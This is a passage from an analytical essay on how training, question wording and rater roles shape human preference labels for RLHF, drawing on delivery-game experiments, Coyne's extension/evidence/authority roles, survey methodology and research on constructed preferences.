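They also argue that regret training had little room to improve on the control group, whose labels already fitted regret more closely than the trained labels fitted partial return. That comparison holds for average loss but reverses for agreement, which was 73% for the untrained labels under regret and 86% for the trained labels under partial return. Because trained raters reached 86% under partial return, a ceiling at 73% would need some explanation other than the limit of what raters can do.

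The success with partial return is the study's best evidence that a rule can be taught separately from values. Subjects learned the rule with one set of rewards and applied it to another, which they could not have done if the course had only taught them which delivery routes were good. The result is weaker evidence that a rule can be taught without affecting values that conflict with the lesson, because the two games have almost the same structure. In both, subjects lose points for moving and lose more on rough ground, small treasures are good, and one ending is very good while another is terrible. Subjects did not have to stop valuing coins to value nuggets correctly, and the same researchers taught both sets of values.

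### Changing the question

The third experiment reworded the question, which takes less effort than a course and requires no calculation. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret. They had chosen these wordings by a ranked vote among themselves.

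The first wording raised agreement with partial return by about 10 points, half as much as training did. The second had no clear effect. Agreement with regret was slightly lower than in the control group (68.7% compared with 69.9%), although the paper's summary table marks this as a non-significant trend in the intended direction. Plots of the labels also suggest that subjects still counted where the van ended up, whichever question they answered. But training towards partial return largely removed that influence.

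In the second follow-up, the researchers added chance to the game by placing tunnels on the map. A van that entered one came out of a tunnel picked at random, so entering was a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it. Two vans that enter the same tunnel have the same regret because the decision is equally good, but one may come out beside the destination and the other far away. Regret and change in expected return therefore predict different labels here, unlike in the original game. The control group's labels agreed with change in expected return 67.8% of the time and with regret 65.9%. These rates are too close to show whether untrained people judge outcomes or decisions.

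To encourage preferences based on regret, the researchers used the decision-making question again. To encourage preferences based on change in expected return, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that subjects would consider both what the van had earned and where it had ended up. Neither question moved labels significantly towards the preference model it was meant to encourage. However, labels from the "start with" question fit regret significantly better than the control group's labels did. The main text gives p < 0.05 for this result, while an appendix gives p < 0.01.

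These results may mean that two or three extra words can push raters towards a rule that nobody intended. If so, designers need to test a wording rather than rely on its apparent meaning. Testing would be harder in practice than it was here, because these researchers knew the reward function and could calculate what each rule predicted.

The labels from the "start with" group fitted better than those of the other two groups under both preference models. We would also expect this if the ten people in that group happened to understand the game better or pay closer attention, whatever question they answered. The result was also one of several comparisons, and some comparisons reach significance by chance. It is a good reason to pilot a question before using it, but weak evidence about this particular question.

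### Following a rule without agreeing with it

The survey of how far trained subjects agreed with their rule, described earlier, gave similar results in both games. Ratings are out of 7.

| Group | Average rating of the rule | Labels that agree with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, same game | 4.2 | 75.5% |
| Regret, same game | 6.3 | 75.4% |
| Partial return, new game | 4.8 | 86.3% |
| Regret, new game | 6.6 | 72.6% |

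The two groups trained towards partial return doubted their rule more than the regret groups doubted theirs, but followed it at least as closely. The group with the highest conformance gave its rule an average rating of only 4.8. Four averages can't establish a general relationship, but they show that high conformance doesn't mean raters accept the rule.

Partial return met with resistance. It can favour a van that collects coins while driving away from its destination, so someone who wants the van to do well has good reason to object.

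This result suggests that training left people's own judgement at least partly intact, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend, because people who had fully absorbed the rule would not have doubted it. But it also means that some of the trained raters' labels probably did not reflect their own judgement.

The survey is too limited to show how much of their own judgement the subjects kept. The people who had taught the rule also asked about it, which may have encouraged polite agreement. No untrained subjects rated the same rules, so we can't tell whether the regret groups already held that view or adopted it because of the training. Subjects in the original game also rated how helpful the explanations had been for their own decisions. The gap there was much smaller, with 5.8 for partial return and 6.4 for regret, so people can apparently find a lesson useful for the task while doubting what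 it teaches.

### Better conformance and worse learning

Designers want raters to conform to the preference model because this should help the learner infer better rewards. To test this, the researchers split each set of labels into training sets of various sizes and estimated a reward function from each. They found the best behaviour under each estimate and scored it with the true rewards, on a scale where 0 means random driving and 1 means the best possible. They counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal and compared how often each group's labels led to near-optimal scores.

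Displaying scores generally improved the results, as did regret training when the learner also assumed regret. But when the learner assumed partial return, labels from people trained towards partial return gave worse results than the control group's labels, even though they fitted that assumption far better.

The likely cause is the choice of segments. As the earlier example with 2 extra points per step showed, partial return can't detect a constant added to every step if both segments have the same number of steps. To detect it, the learner needs pairs in which one segment ends early. Suppose that segment E reaches the destination in one move and earns 50, while segment F spends three moves on plain road and loses 3. E leads by 53. If we add a constant *c* to every step, E gains *c* and F gains 3*c*, so the lead becomes

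53 − 2*c*

A rater who picks E now gives evidence against large values of *c*. If *c* were 30, for instance, F would score 7 higher than E. One such label does not determine *c*, but it favors a low reward for each step. Without that evidence, the agent may learn to avoid the destination, as in the earlier example.

Knox and colleagues had found that a learner assuming partial return needs pairs of this kind at both the destination and the sheep. In the display experiment, the researchers followed that earlier method and deliberately collected such pairs in a second round, with 25 more people who saw partial return, 22 who saw regret and 8 in the control group. For the training experiment, they generated segments from random moves to imitate ordinary data collection. One segment ended early in 72 of the 500 pairs, but these evidently did not include enough of the kind the learner needs.

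To check this explanation, they added 50 pairs in which one segment reached the destination early and the other did not end. A program labelled these pairs by applying partial return to the true rewards. Learning with partial return then improved for all three groups at every training set size. This is good evidence that the missing pairs were at least part of the problem, but it doesn't show that trained people would have labelled them correctly, because the program's labels were perfect and came directly from the rewards the learner was meant to infer.

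With larger training sets, a learner that assumed partial return did best with labels from people trained towards *regret*, so a designer who chose between these datasets by their fit to partial return would have picked the wrong one. The researchers suggest that the learner had learned the optimal advantage and used it as a reward, the harmless mistake that Knox and colleagues had described in 2023, but they have not tested this.

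The opposite mismatch occurred in the spaceship game, where regret training did not improve conformance, but the resulting labels still led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's did. The decision-making question gave similar results in the original game. The treated groups may have made their mistakes on less important pairs, since agreement counts every label equally but the learner depends more on some than on others. The results could also be due to chance. The researchers judged them by looking at curves, without a statistical test, and although they reshuffled the labels ten times, the labels always came from the same few people.

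The paper concludes that all the training interventions led to better-aligned reward functions, but its summary table lists the opposite effect for training towards partial return in the original game and attributes it to the missing pairs. The table is correct about the effect. The conclusion would be accurate if limited to the spaceship game, where both kinds of training helped.

Conformance is therefore an incomplete measure of a dataset's quality, even when nobody disputes the raters' values. A buyer also needs to know which segments the raters compared and whether an agent trained on the labels behaves well.

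### Whether subjects learned the rule or the game

One objection is that training only taught people the rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that no group in the three original experiments produced the best-fitting labels under both preference models. They accept that people may also have learned something about the rewards, but they expect the effect to be small.

The evidence that training changed people's criteria is convincing for partial return. Labels from people trained to use partial return fitted it better than the control group's labels did, and fitted regret worse. A better understanding of the game can't explain the worse fit to regret, but learning to ignore the van's prospects can. The same pattern appeared in the spaceship game.

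The evidence for regret is less clear. In the original game, both models fitted the labels from people trained towards regret better than they fitted the control group's. Some of that improvement could come from understanding the game better, because the course gave these subjects extra practice in working out what the van could still earn. It could also come from following regret more consistently, which could improve the fit under both models because partial return is one component of regret. The data don't separate the two explanations, though the failure of regret training to carry over to a new game is consistent with the first.

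### Small groups and uneven exclusions

All the experiments after the first had nine or ten people in each group, and the significance tests were run on labels rather than people. In the training experiment, for example, the main test compares nearly 500 labels from one group with labels on the same pairs from another, but each group had ten people who supplied about 50 labels each. If one person is careless or has an unusual idea of good driving, that is likely to affect all 50 of their labels. Using the same pairs for each group controls for differences between pairs but not between people.

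Suppose, using an invented figure, that people's underlying agreement with a rule varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference between two groups of ten people, with 50 labels each, would then have a standard error of about 5 points. The 22-point effect of partial return training is more than four times that and would be very hard to attribute to luck. The 7-point effect of regret training is only a little larger than the standard error, so it could easily be due to which people ended up in which group. The researchers estimated how much data they needed by finding how many labels from the first experiment would reliably show an effect, which doesn't establish how many people were needed.

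Exclusions make the comparison harder to interpret. Besides applying the sheep filter described earlier, the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6 on the comprehension survey, a cutoff they chose after looking at the spread of scores.

| Experiment | Control | Trained or asked towards partial return | Trained or asked towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9 of 19 excluded | 9 of 19 excluded | 1 of 11 excluded |
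| New wording | 11 of 20 excluded | 9 of 18 excluded | 13 of 22 excluded |

The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the wording experiment. They also excluded people from the first experiment but lost the records, so the number is unknown. The wording experiment has only nine people per group because the researchers could not find a tenth person who passed in the regret-question group before the pool of available subjects might have changed.

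People took the survey after training, so training could have affected their scores even though the groups were randomly assigned. The regret group kept nearly everyone, while the control group lost almost half. If regret training taught people the game, some of its effect on labels may come from better understanding, as the objection claims. If the difference in losses was due to chance, the control group was left with only its stronger members, and the comparison may understate the training's effect. The partial return group lost as many people as the control group, so the imbalance doesn't affect its results in the same way.

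High exclusion rates also limit who the results apply to. The subjects who remained could learn a point system from a short online lesson and were willing to use it. Raters who judge political arguments or medical advice may have more trouble learning a rule, and more reason to resist it.

A search found no replications of the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and no published replies to it. The results for training and wording therefore still depend on data from 117 people.

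## Deciding whose judgment the labels should represent

In the delivery game, the researchers wrote the values themselves, so it was clear whose values the labels should express. Developers who train raters for a real product must first decide whose values they want, because that determines whether the training has corrupted a label. Suppose a rater who dislikes coins learns to pick the segment with more of them. The training has corrupted the label if the developer wanted to know what the rater cares about, but it has succeeded if the developer wanted someone to apply the company's own scoring to thousands of segments that its staff have no time to watch.

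### Three roles for a rater

Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles for raters in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters may extend the designers' judgment by answering as they think the designers would. They may supply evidence about facts, such as whether a statement is true, or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may hold authority, so that their answers count because of who they are, as voters' choices do.

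The raters' role affects how a designer should respond when they disagree. If the raters are extending the designer's judgment, the designer can overrule them. If they supply evidence, the designer has a reason to reconsider. If they hold authority, the designer has a reason to go along with them even while thinking they are wrong. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have such authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company has accepted that it is bound by the group's decisions.

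Each role calls for a different way of running the work:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | What to check labels against | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | The designers' own answers, or agreement between raters | Majority answer |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Whether an output is true, given what the rater knows | Agreement between raters | Usually the majority answer |
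| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or good judges of the community | Whether the community would find an output offensive | Neither the designers' answers nor agreement | The share of raters who give each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Whether the system should be able to produce an output | Neither the designers' answers nor agreement | A fair procedure, with majority rule as a starting point |

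How labels are combined changes what a preference model learns. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer reply A to reply B. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all 100 labels puts A ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points. If the training data include only the majority answer, A has won every recorded comparison of this pair, and the fit by itself sets no upper limit on A's lead. Now suppose a training course raises the number of raters who prefer A from 60 to 90. With all 100 labels, A's lead rises to ln(90/10), or about 2.2 points, so the model represents the effect of the course as a strong preference for A.

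Higher agreement after training is therefore an improvement only if raters are supposed to agree, as they are when they all apply one company's policy. If the labels are meant to represent a divided community, training that makes its members answer alike removes part of what the developer set out to measure.

### Teaching how to report and teaching what is better

Suppose a company collects comparisons of long conversations with a chatbot. A reporting lesson might teach raters to judge a conversation by what it has achieved so far (its partial return) and ignore where it seems to be heading. An outcome lesson might teach them that a chatbot should stay out of political disputes.

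If the raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, both lessons are legitimate, and substitution is the purpose of the work. The risk is that too little substitution happens. Raters who take only the reporting lesson may apply partial return faithfully to their own politics, and their labels could fit the preference model as closely as if they had applied the company's. So high conformance can't show that the raters are extending the designers' judgment either. The designers can check this by labeling a random sample of the same pairs themselves and comparing the answers, which would make no sense if they wanted independent opinions.

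When raters supply evidence about a fact, an outcome lesson can improve the labels. Raters who learn the current dosing table for a medicine will catch more errors in a chatbot's medical advice. But nobody can cite their labels as evidence that the table is right, because they all learned it from the same course. Coyne refers here to Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about how majorities improve on individuals. If each of 101 raters judges independently and is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 repeat what the course taught them, the majority is right only as often as the course is. A reporting lesson leaves the raters independent, as long as its practice examples don't reveal the answers.

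If the labels are meant to represent a community's views, the outcome lesson defeats the purpose, because the company would get back its own opinion on political neutrality. The reporting lesson is acceptable in principle. Surveys often ask people to answer in an unfamiliar format, and the answers are still theirs if they can use the format to express what they think.

Authority is the hardest case. Coyne lists practices that suppress the independence on which authority rests, including choosing raters who agree with the designers, overriding raters when they deviate, and calibrating them with worked examples. The course that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used contains a worked example and marked practice, so a strict reading of Coyne's list would rule it out for any panel meant to represent the public. That seems too strict for a lesson that only teaches raters how to report their preferences,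 since teaching voters to rank candidates on a ballot doesn't teach them whom to prefer.

The comparison with a ballot is imperfect because, under partial return, raters must ignore things they may think important. Subjects in the delivery game followed that rule while doubting it. A panel with real authority should therefore agree to the rule before labeling starts. It should also see how the finished system behaves and have the power to reject it.

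### Combining the roles

A company may want the same labels to serve in several roles. Coyne calls the combination of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", because a panel can't be independent of the designers and also answer as they would. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, since the raters would be aiming at two different standards. Evidence and authority are more compatible. For example, we may have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Coyne takes this comparison from the philosopher David Estlund.

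Extension and evidence conflict except when the designer's own wish is to follow the community's standards, whatever they are. Raters who serve that wish should know the community rather than resemble the designer. Anyone who trains raters may be too quick to claim this exception, because a company can sincerely want to follow the community's standards and still grade the practice answers by its staff's impression of them. The labels then extend the staff's guess about the community. To count as evidence about the community, they would need support from elsewhere, such as a survey of people who never took the training.

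When instructions are vague, raters can mix roles unintentionally. If they are told only to pick the more "harmless" reply, some may answer for the company, some for the community and some for themselves. Teaching them how to report their judgments doesn't fix this, because they can all apply the same reporting rule to different standards.

A company may also misdescribe whose judgment its labels represent. Coyne calls this misattribution and considers it particularly serious. If a company trains raters on its own answers and then says the public's preferences shaped its product, the raters appear partly responsible for harmful outputs, even though the company made the decisions.

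### Surveys and content rules

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe RLHF as a hybrid of two older practices, survey research and content moderation. Developers elicit, filter and combine people's judgments, as survey researchers do, and the result determines what the system may produce, much as content moderation determines what may appear on a platform. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that current RLHF projects fall short as surveys in defining their populations, measuring what they claim to measure, and combining and interpreting the answers. They also argue that these projects embed content rules so deeply in a system that outsiders struggle to examine them.

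Much of the difficulty comes from using one set of labels both to survey raters' opinions and to apply a policy. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, urge dataset creators to pick one aim. In descriptive annotation, the creators encourage raters to give their own views, so that the dataset works as a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, they write one belief into guidelines and ask raters to apply it. Neither is better in general, but a dataset made without choosing between them does not survey opinion or apply a policy consistently.

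"Descriptive" and "prescriptive" had a different meaning for preference models, where "descriptive" meant changing the model to fit the raters and "prescriptive" meant training the raters to fit the model. The two distinctions are independent, so a developer can combine the prescriptive remedy with descriptive annotation by teaching everyone the same reporting rule and asking each person to apply it to their own views.

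Röttger and colleagues tested how far guidelines can replace raters' own views. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

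| Group | Question and guidance | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Correcting for chance matters a great deal here because most of the labels were the same. The κ of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, close to the observed 73.9%.

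Raters disagreed about as much when asked about "criteria" and given a short definition as when asked for their feelings, and they disagreed on the same posts. With detailed guidelines, they agreed almost unanimously. This is strong evidence that written instruction can make people apply a standard other than their own, and it involves real social judgments, unlike the experiments with coins and sheep. It doesn't show whether anyone in the prescriptive group came to believe the guidelines. That wouldn't matter for a content policy, but it would matter to anyone using the labels to study public opinion on hate speech, because the labels reflect the guidelines.

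### Whether a trained sample still represents its population

Survey researchers separate errors in who answers from errors in what the answers measure. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, apply the same division to labelling. Recruiting a representative panel addresses who answers, but training affects what the answers measure. After training, a panel can still match the population in age, income and politics while its labels no longer match the population's views.

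Suppose half of a population values coins at +1 and half at −1, and a perfectly representative panel takes a course that gives the trainers' coin value of +1 a weight of one half (λ = 1/2 in the earlier formula for partial substitution). The estimates are then +1 for the first half of the panel and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5 instead of 0, and nobody in the data appears to dislike coins. A panel ten times as large would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centered on 0.5.

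Survey researchers can often correct an unbalanced sample by weighting. If young people make up a tenth of the sample but a fifth of the population, each young person's answer can count double. Weighting can't undo the effect of the course, because training has moved the answers inside every group. If λ were known and equal for everyone, a statistician could reverse the formula, but λ can't be determined from the labels, and people probably differ in how much they absorb. A compliant rater who values coins at 0 and gives the course half the weight would appear to value them at 0.5. A stubborn rater who values them at 0.2 and ignores the course would appear to value them at 0.2, so the compliant rater would wrongly appear to value coins more. If compliance varies with education or with how badly people need the work, training would distort some groups' views more than others'.

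Courses also change who remains on the panel. The delivery-game training experiment lost 19 of its 49 participants. A representative panel that lost people at that rate would stay representative only if those who failed thought like those who passed. Screening can also change the labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from existing datasets, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, though this doesn't show which verdicts were right.

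Most labelling projects have too few raters per item to represent a population's opinion well, so they have little representativeness to lose. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on a single item takes dozens or hundreds of raters, and cite a study that collected judgments from 641 people but on only 15 items. Eckman and colleagues report that large labelling projects usually use about three raters per item.

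A sample can therefore stay representative after a reporting lesson if the lesson doesn't change its members' values and nearly all of them can pass it. After an outcome lesson, the sample represents at most what the population would say if everyone took the same course. That differs from public opinion, but a developer might reasonably want to know it for a technical subject on which few people start with a view, if the course presented the main positions fairly.

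### Consent and disclosure

Whatever role raters have, developers owe them an honest account of what a training course is for. How far the raters' consent to the course makes their labels valid depends on that role.

Consent helps most with extension. People who knowingly take a job applying company policy have agreed to set their own views aside, so they mislead nobody by doing it. Consent helps little with evidence, because someone can willingly take a course and still be changed by it, which leaves the labels as ambiguous as before. Disclosure might help indirectly. Raters may find it easier to keep their own view of coins if they know that the course teaches only a way of reporting and that nobody will mark them down for that view.

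If a panel's authority comes from representing other people, the raters' consent to a training course isn't enough. They can consent for themselves, but they can't give up other people's claim to representation. The company needs to disclose the course publicly so that those people can object. Disclosure corrects a false description of the labels, but it doesn't make a panel representative if the company taught its members what to prefer.

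*Locating Risk* (2025) examines how the people who design content tasks warn workers about risks. It finds that disclosure often depends on the individual designer's judgment and is not an enforceable duty. It is also unclear how far the warnings support informed consent. Explaining the aims of a training course to raters would be harder than warning them about risks, and telling them too much could itself influence their answers.

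Eckman and colleagues note that labellers usually don't count as human subjects, because they perform a task and nobody is studying them. Research on labellers, they add, clearly does involve human subjects. A company that tests its raters before and after a course to see whether their values have changed is studying them, and should expect to need the consent and review that such research requires.

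### The case for designers' control

So far, the designers' influence has appeared mainly as a source of contamination. There are good reasons to want it.

One is accountability. Coyne argues that extension keeps responsibility with the developers, while evidence and authority disperse responsibility by giving developers grounds for leaving the raters' judgments alone. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, "our panel preferred that answer" is a poor defence, and a few dozen anonymous contractors can't answer for the harm. Written guidelines also state beliefs openly, so critics can review and challenge them. Röttger and colleagues count this among the main benefits of prescriptive annotation.

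Consistency is another reason to use a written policy. Users can fairly expect a system to treat similar requests alike, and labels with a κ of 0.20 are a poor basis for that. When raters disagree under a written policy, either someone has misapplied a guideline or the guideline is unclear, and the designers can correct both problems. Under descriptive annotation, they can't easily tell a mistake from a sincere difference of opinion.

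Safety limits may be the best reason for labels to represent the company's judgment. Somebody has to define harm, and leaving it undefined can cause problems. When Anthropic collected its Helpful and Harmless dataset in 2022, it mostly let crowdworkers interpret those two words as they saw fit, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of crowds. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They found quality problems and failures in how it conceptualises harm, which can lead models to behave less safely towards some demographic groups than others. This supports defining harm carefully, but doesn't show that a company must do it alone. Some limits also shouldn't depend on a vote. A company that refuses to help people build weapons has no reason to stop refusing because most raters preferred the helpful answer.

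There are also serious objections. Extension lets an arbitrary few make decisions that affect many people, which Coyne describes as a risk of elitism and paternalism. Consistent labels reproduce the designers' mistakes as well as their insights, and near-unanimity makes the mistakes harder to notice. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief to encode can disregard minority views, and that no guideline covers every case, so raters still use their own opinions in the cases it misses. Outsiders can hold a company accountable only if they can read its guidelines, so a company that keeps them secret avoids the scrutiny that would justify its control.

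On balance, the case for company control is convincing for safety limits and house style, provided the company publishes what it taught raters. It is weak for contested political questions, where the main reason to consult the public is that the company shouldn't decide alone.

### Choosing a role for each question

Coyne suggests that the choice should depend on what standard, if any, settles the question. If the answer is right or wrong whatever anyone believes, as with the dose of a medicine, raters should normally supply evidence about that fact. If the answer depends on a community's attitudes, as with whether lyrics are offensive, raters should supply evidence about those attitudes. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, evidence is the wrong model, and the remaining options are extension and authority. The designers' property rights are a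 reason to choose extension for something like a chatbot's tone of voice, while democratic legitimacy is a reason to choose authority for political controversies.

One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether to refuse is a question of legitimacy, so Coyne assigns that question to authority. A single comparison can raise two questions that belong to different roles, and one label can't record the answers to both. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities, each with its own raters, instructions and checks.

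This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. Coyne replies that any method that produces a single score already contains such a weighting, usually unstated. Someone must also first decide which questions have factual answers and which are matters of reasonable disagreement. At present the company decides this, so its judgment shapes even the parts of the work where it defers to others.

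Separate labels also require separate training. Someone who has just learned a company's rules on political neutrality is a poor choice for a panel on what the public thinks about politics, even if the panel's instructions are neutral.

### What developers have disclosed

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually frank account of whose judgment went into a language model, in this case InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Several groups influenced the labels. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote their instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts, and the labellers couldn't see the context in which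 an answer would appear. The researchers said they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, and did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

Coyne classes this work as extension and points out that OpenAI also screened applicants by how often they agreed with the researchers. On that reading, teaching the labellers to answer as the researchers would did not corrupt the labels. But it would be a mistake to cite those labels as evidence of what people in general want.

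Companies have since disclosed much less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to examine the public documentation of six families of language models. OpenAI had reported the number, age and education of its InstructGPT labellers, but Chalkidis found nothing further about how it hired, selected or prepared raters for its models from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Anthropic states in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside platforms manage its data workers, and it lists the kinds of task they do. Google makes general statements about good practice in its Gemini documents but gives no details of training or screening. D'Alonzo and colleagues, who read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, also conclude that companies now disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose values a deployed system reflects. A buyer usually can't tell from such documents which role the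 raters had or whether a training course changed their answers.

### What a dataset's documentation should state

Eckman and colleagues recommend releasing the instructions, images of the labelling screen and the method of selecting labellers, and reporting who they were. Datasets from trained raters need more than this. The documentation should state:

- Whose judgment the labels represent, separately for each question the raters answered, and who made that choice.
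- The population the raters stand for, if any, how the developer recruited them, and how many people left or failed at each stage, with the reasons.
- The preference model that the course aimed at, and the full course, including worked examples and practice pairs.
- Who decided which practice answers were correct, by what scoring, and whether the practice material took a position on anything that the labels are meant to measure.
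- The exact wording of each question, and any score or suggestion on the screen.
- What the raters knew about the purpose of the course, and what they could do when they disagreed with it.
- Each rater's individual labels under a pseudonym, before any majority vote, so that a buyer can see how divided the raters were.
- The guideline behind each label, where guidelines applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that this link usually disappears during annotation, and proposes recording it for every item.
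- Which labels the developer removed, overruled or generated with a model, and how it weighted the different qualities when they conflicted.
- The uses that the labels can't support. Labels from raters who learned a company's policy, for instance, should carry a warning against treating them as a survey of opinion.

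## Checking whether raters hold a preference before they are asked

The worry about substitution assumes that raters had values on the matter before training began. This is true of the coin-disliker by stipulation, but a real rater who compares two chatbot answers about inheritance tax may have had no view before seeing them.

Psychologists call a preference constructed if a person forms it while answering, using cues in the question and the setting. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, repeats three views of values from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. Values may be like body temperature, which exists before anyone measures it and is reported with some error. They may be like the multiplication table, which people simply know. Or they may form only when somebody asks. The Bradley-Terry model, with its fixed scores and random variation, fits the first view, but Slovic's evidence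 favours the third.

### Bets that people choose but price lower

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. The students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they gave the lowest price they would accept for each bet. If choices and prices reflect the same underlying value, people should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But when students had chosen the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 83% of the time.

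Two more experiments changed the price question and the stakes. The last two columns give shares of the choices people made for each kind of bet.

| People | Price they named | Stakes | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
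| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real winnings | 56% | 11% |

Random mistakes can't explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which a proportion *p* of people truly prefer the safe bet, and everyone sometimes makes mistakes when choosing and when pricing. They calculated the value of *p*(1 − *p*) that each set of results would require. This value can't exceed 0.25, but all three experiments required more. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern either, since students who reversed had reported preferences as strong as those of students who didn't. A learner that allows for some random answers, as Christiano and colleagues' did, therefore can't account for these reversals.

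One student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment chose a 35-in-36 chance of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points three times in a row, but he finally priced the first bet at 400 points and the second at 550. An experimenter could sell him the second bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the first, which he preferred, and buy the first back for 400. He would then be 150 points poorer and own neither bet.

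The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 people and urged them to resolve their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how trading on those answers would lose them points. Two refused and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. The interviews are an early case of training people to fit a model. The trading argument gives people a reason to make their answers agree, but no reason to change the price rather than the choice. Nine people became more consistent, but their new answers don't show which bet they had preferred, if either.

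Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people do the two tasks. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually too little. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the odds. Slovic reviews later work that supports this. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when researchers replaced cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and dinners, which don't translate directly into a price. Reversals also occurred when no gamble was involved. Offered $1,600 in 18 months or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

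Something similar could happen with language models. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* distinguishes ratings, which score one answer alone, from rankings, which compare answers. Some developers build comparisons out of ratings. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, pairs high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. The gambling experiments give a reason to doubt that the same raters would put the answers in the same order if they compared them directly.

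### Basic values and particular answers

A constructed preference can still draw on something the person cares about. In *Value Elicitation* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of possibilities. At one end, people have articulated values, so they already know what they think about the question. At the other, they have only basic values, such as caring about honesty or their family's safety, and must work out what these imply for the case in front of them. Fischhoff expected people to have articulated values on matters they have experienced, have a stake in and have heard others discuss. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic explain in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2012) that people have to construct some preferences because they can't know what they want in every possible situation.

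Most raters have an articulated preference for winning $10 over losing $10, but few have one about how a chatbot should describe a patient's odds of survival to relatives. Nearly all raters care about both honesty and kindness, but those without such a preference have to decide how to weigh the two when they are asked, and their decision may depend on whatever the question brings to mind.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

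In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) show that a person's answers can look orderly even when an irrelevant number set their level. In the first of six experiments, they showed 55 students six products, including a cordless keyboard, bottles of wine and a box of chocolates. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of the answers led to real purchases, so the students had a reason to answer carefully.

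Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

In another experiment, researchers played people an unpleasant noise. They asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would do so for 50 cents, then asked everyone how much payment they would need. The 50-cent group wanted about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group wanted about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the difference between the groups did not shrink as they heard more of the noise.

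The starting number changed how people traded a product or a noise against money, but their ranking of similar things stayed sensible. This suggests that training is much less likely to distort some of a rater's comparisons than others. A rater who likes coins will pick two coins over one whatever a trainer mentioned first. But one remark or practice pair could set how many extra moves the rater thinks a coin is worth, because that is a trade-off between unlike things.

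Consistent answers may not show that a rater held a preference before being asked. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable before a person's first decision and largely fixed afterwards. A rater who picks up the value of a coin from the first practice pair could then apply it consistently to a thousand other pairs and repeat the same answers when asked again.

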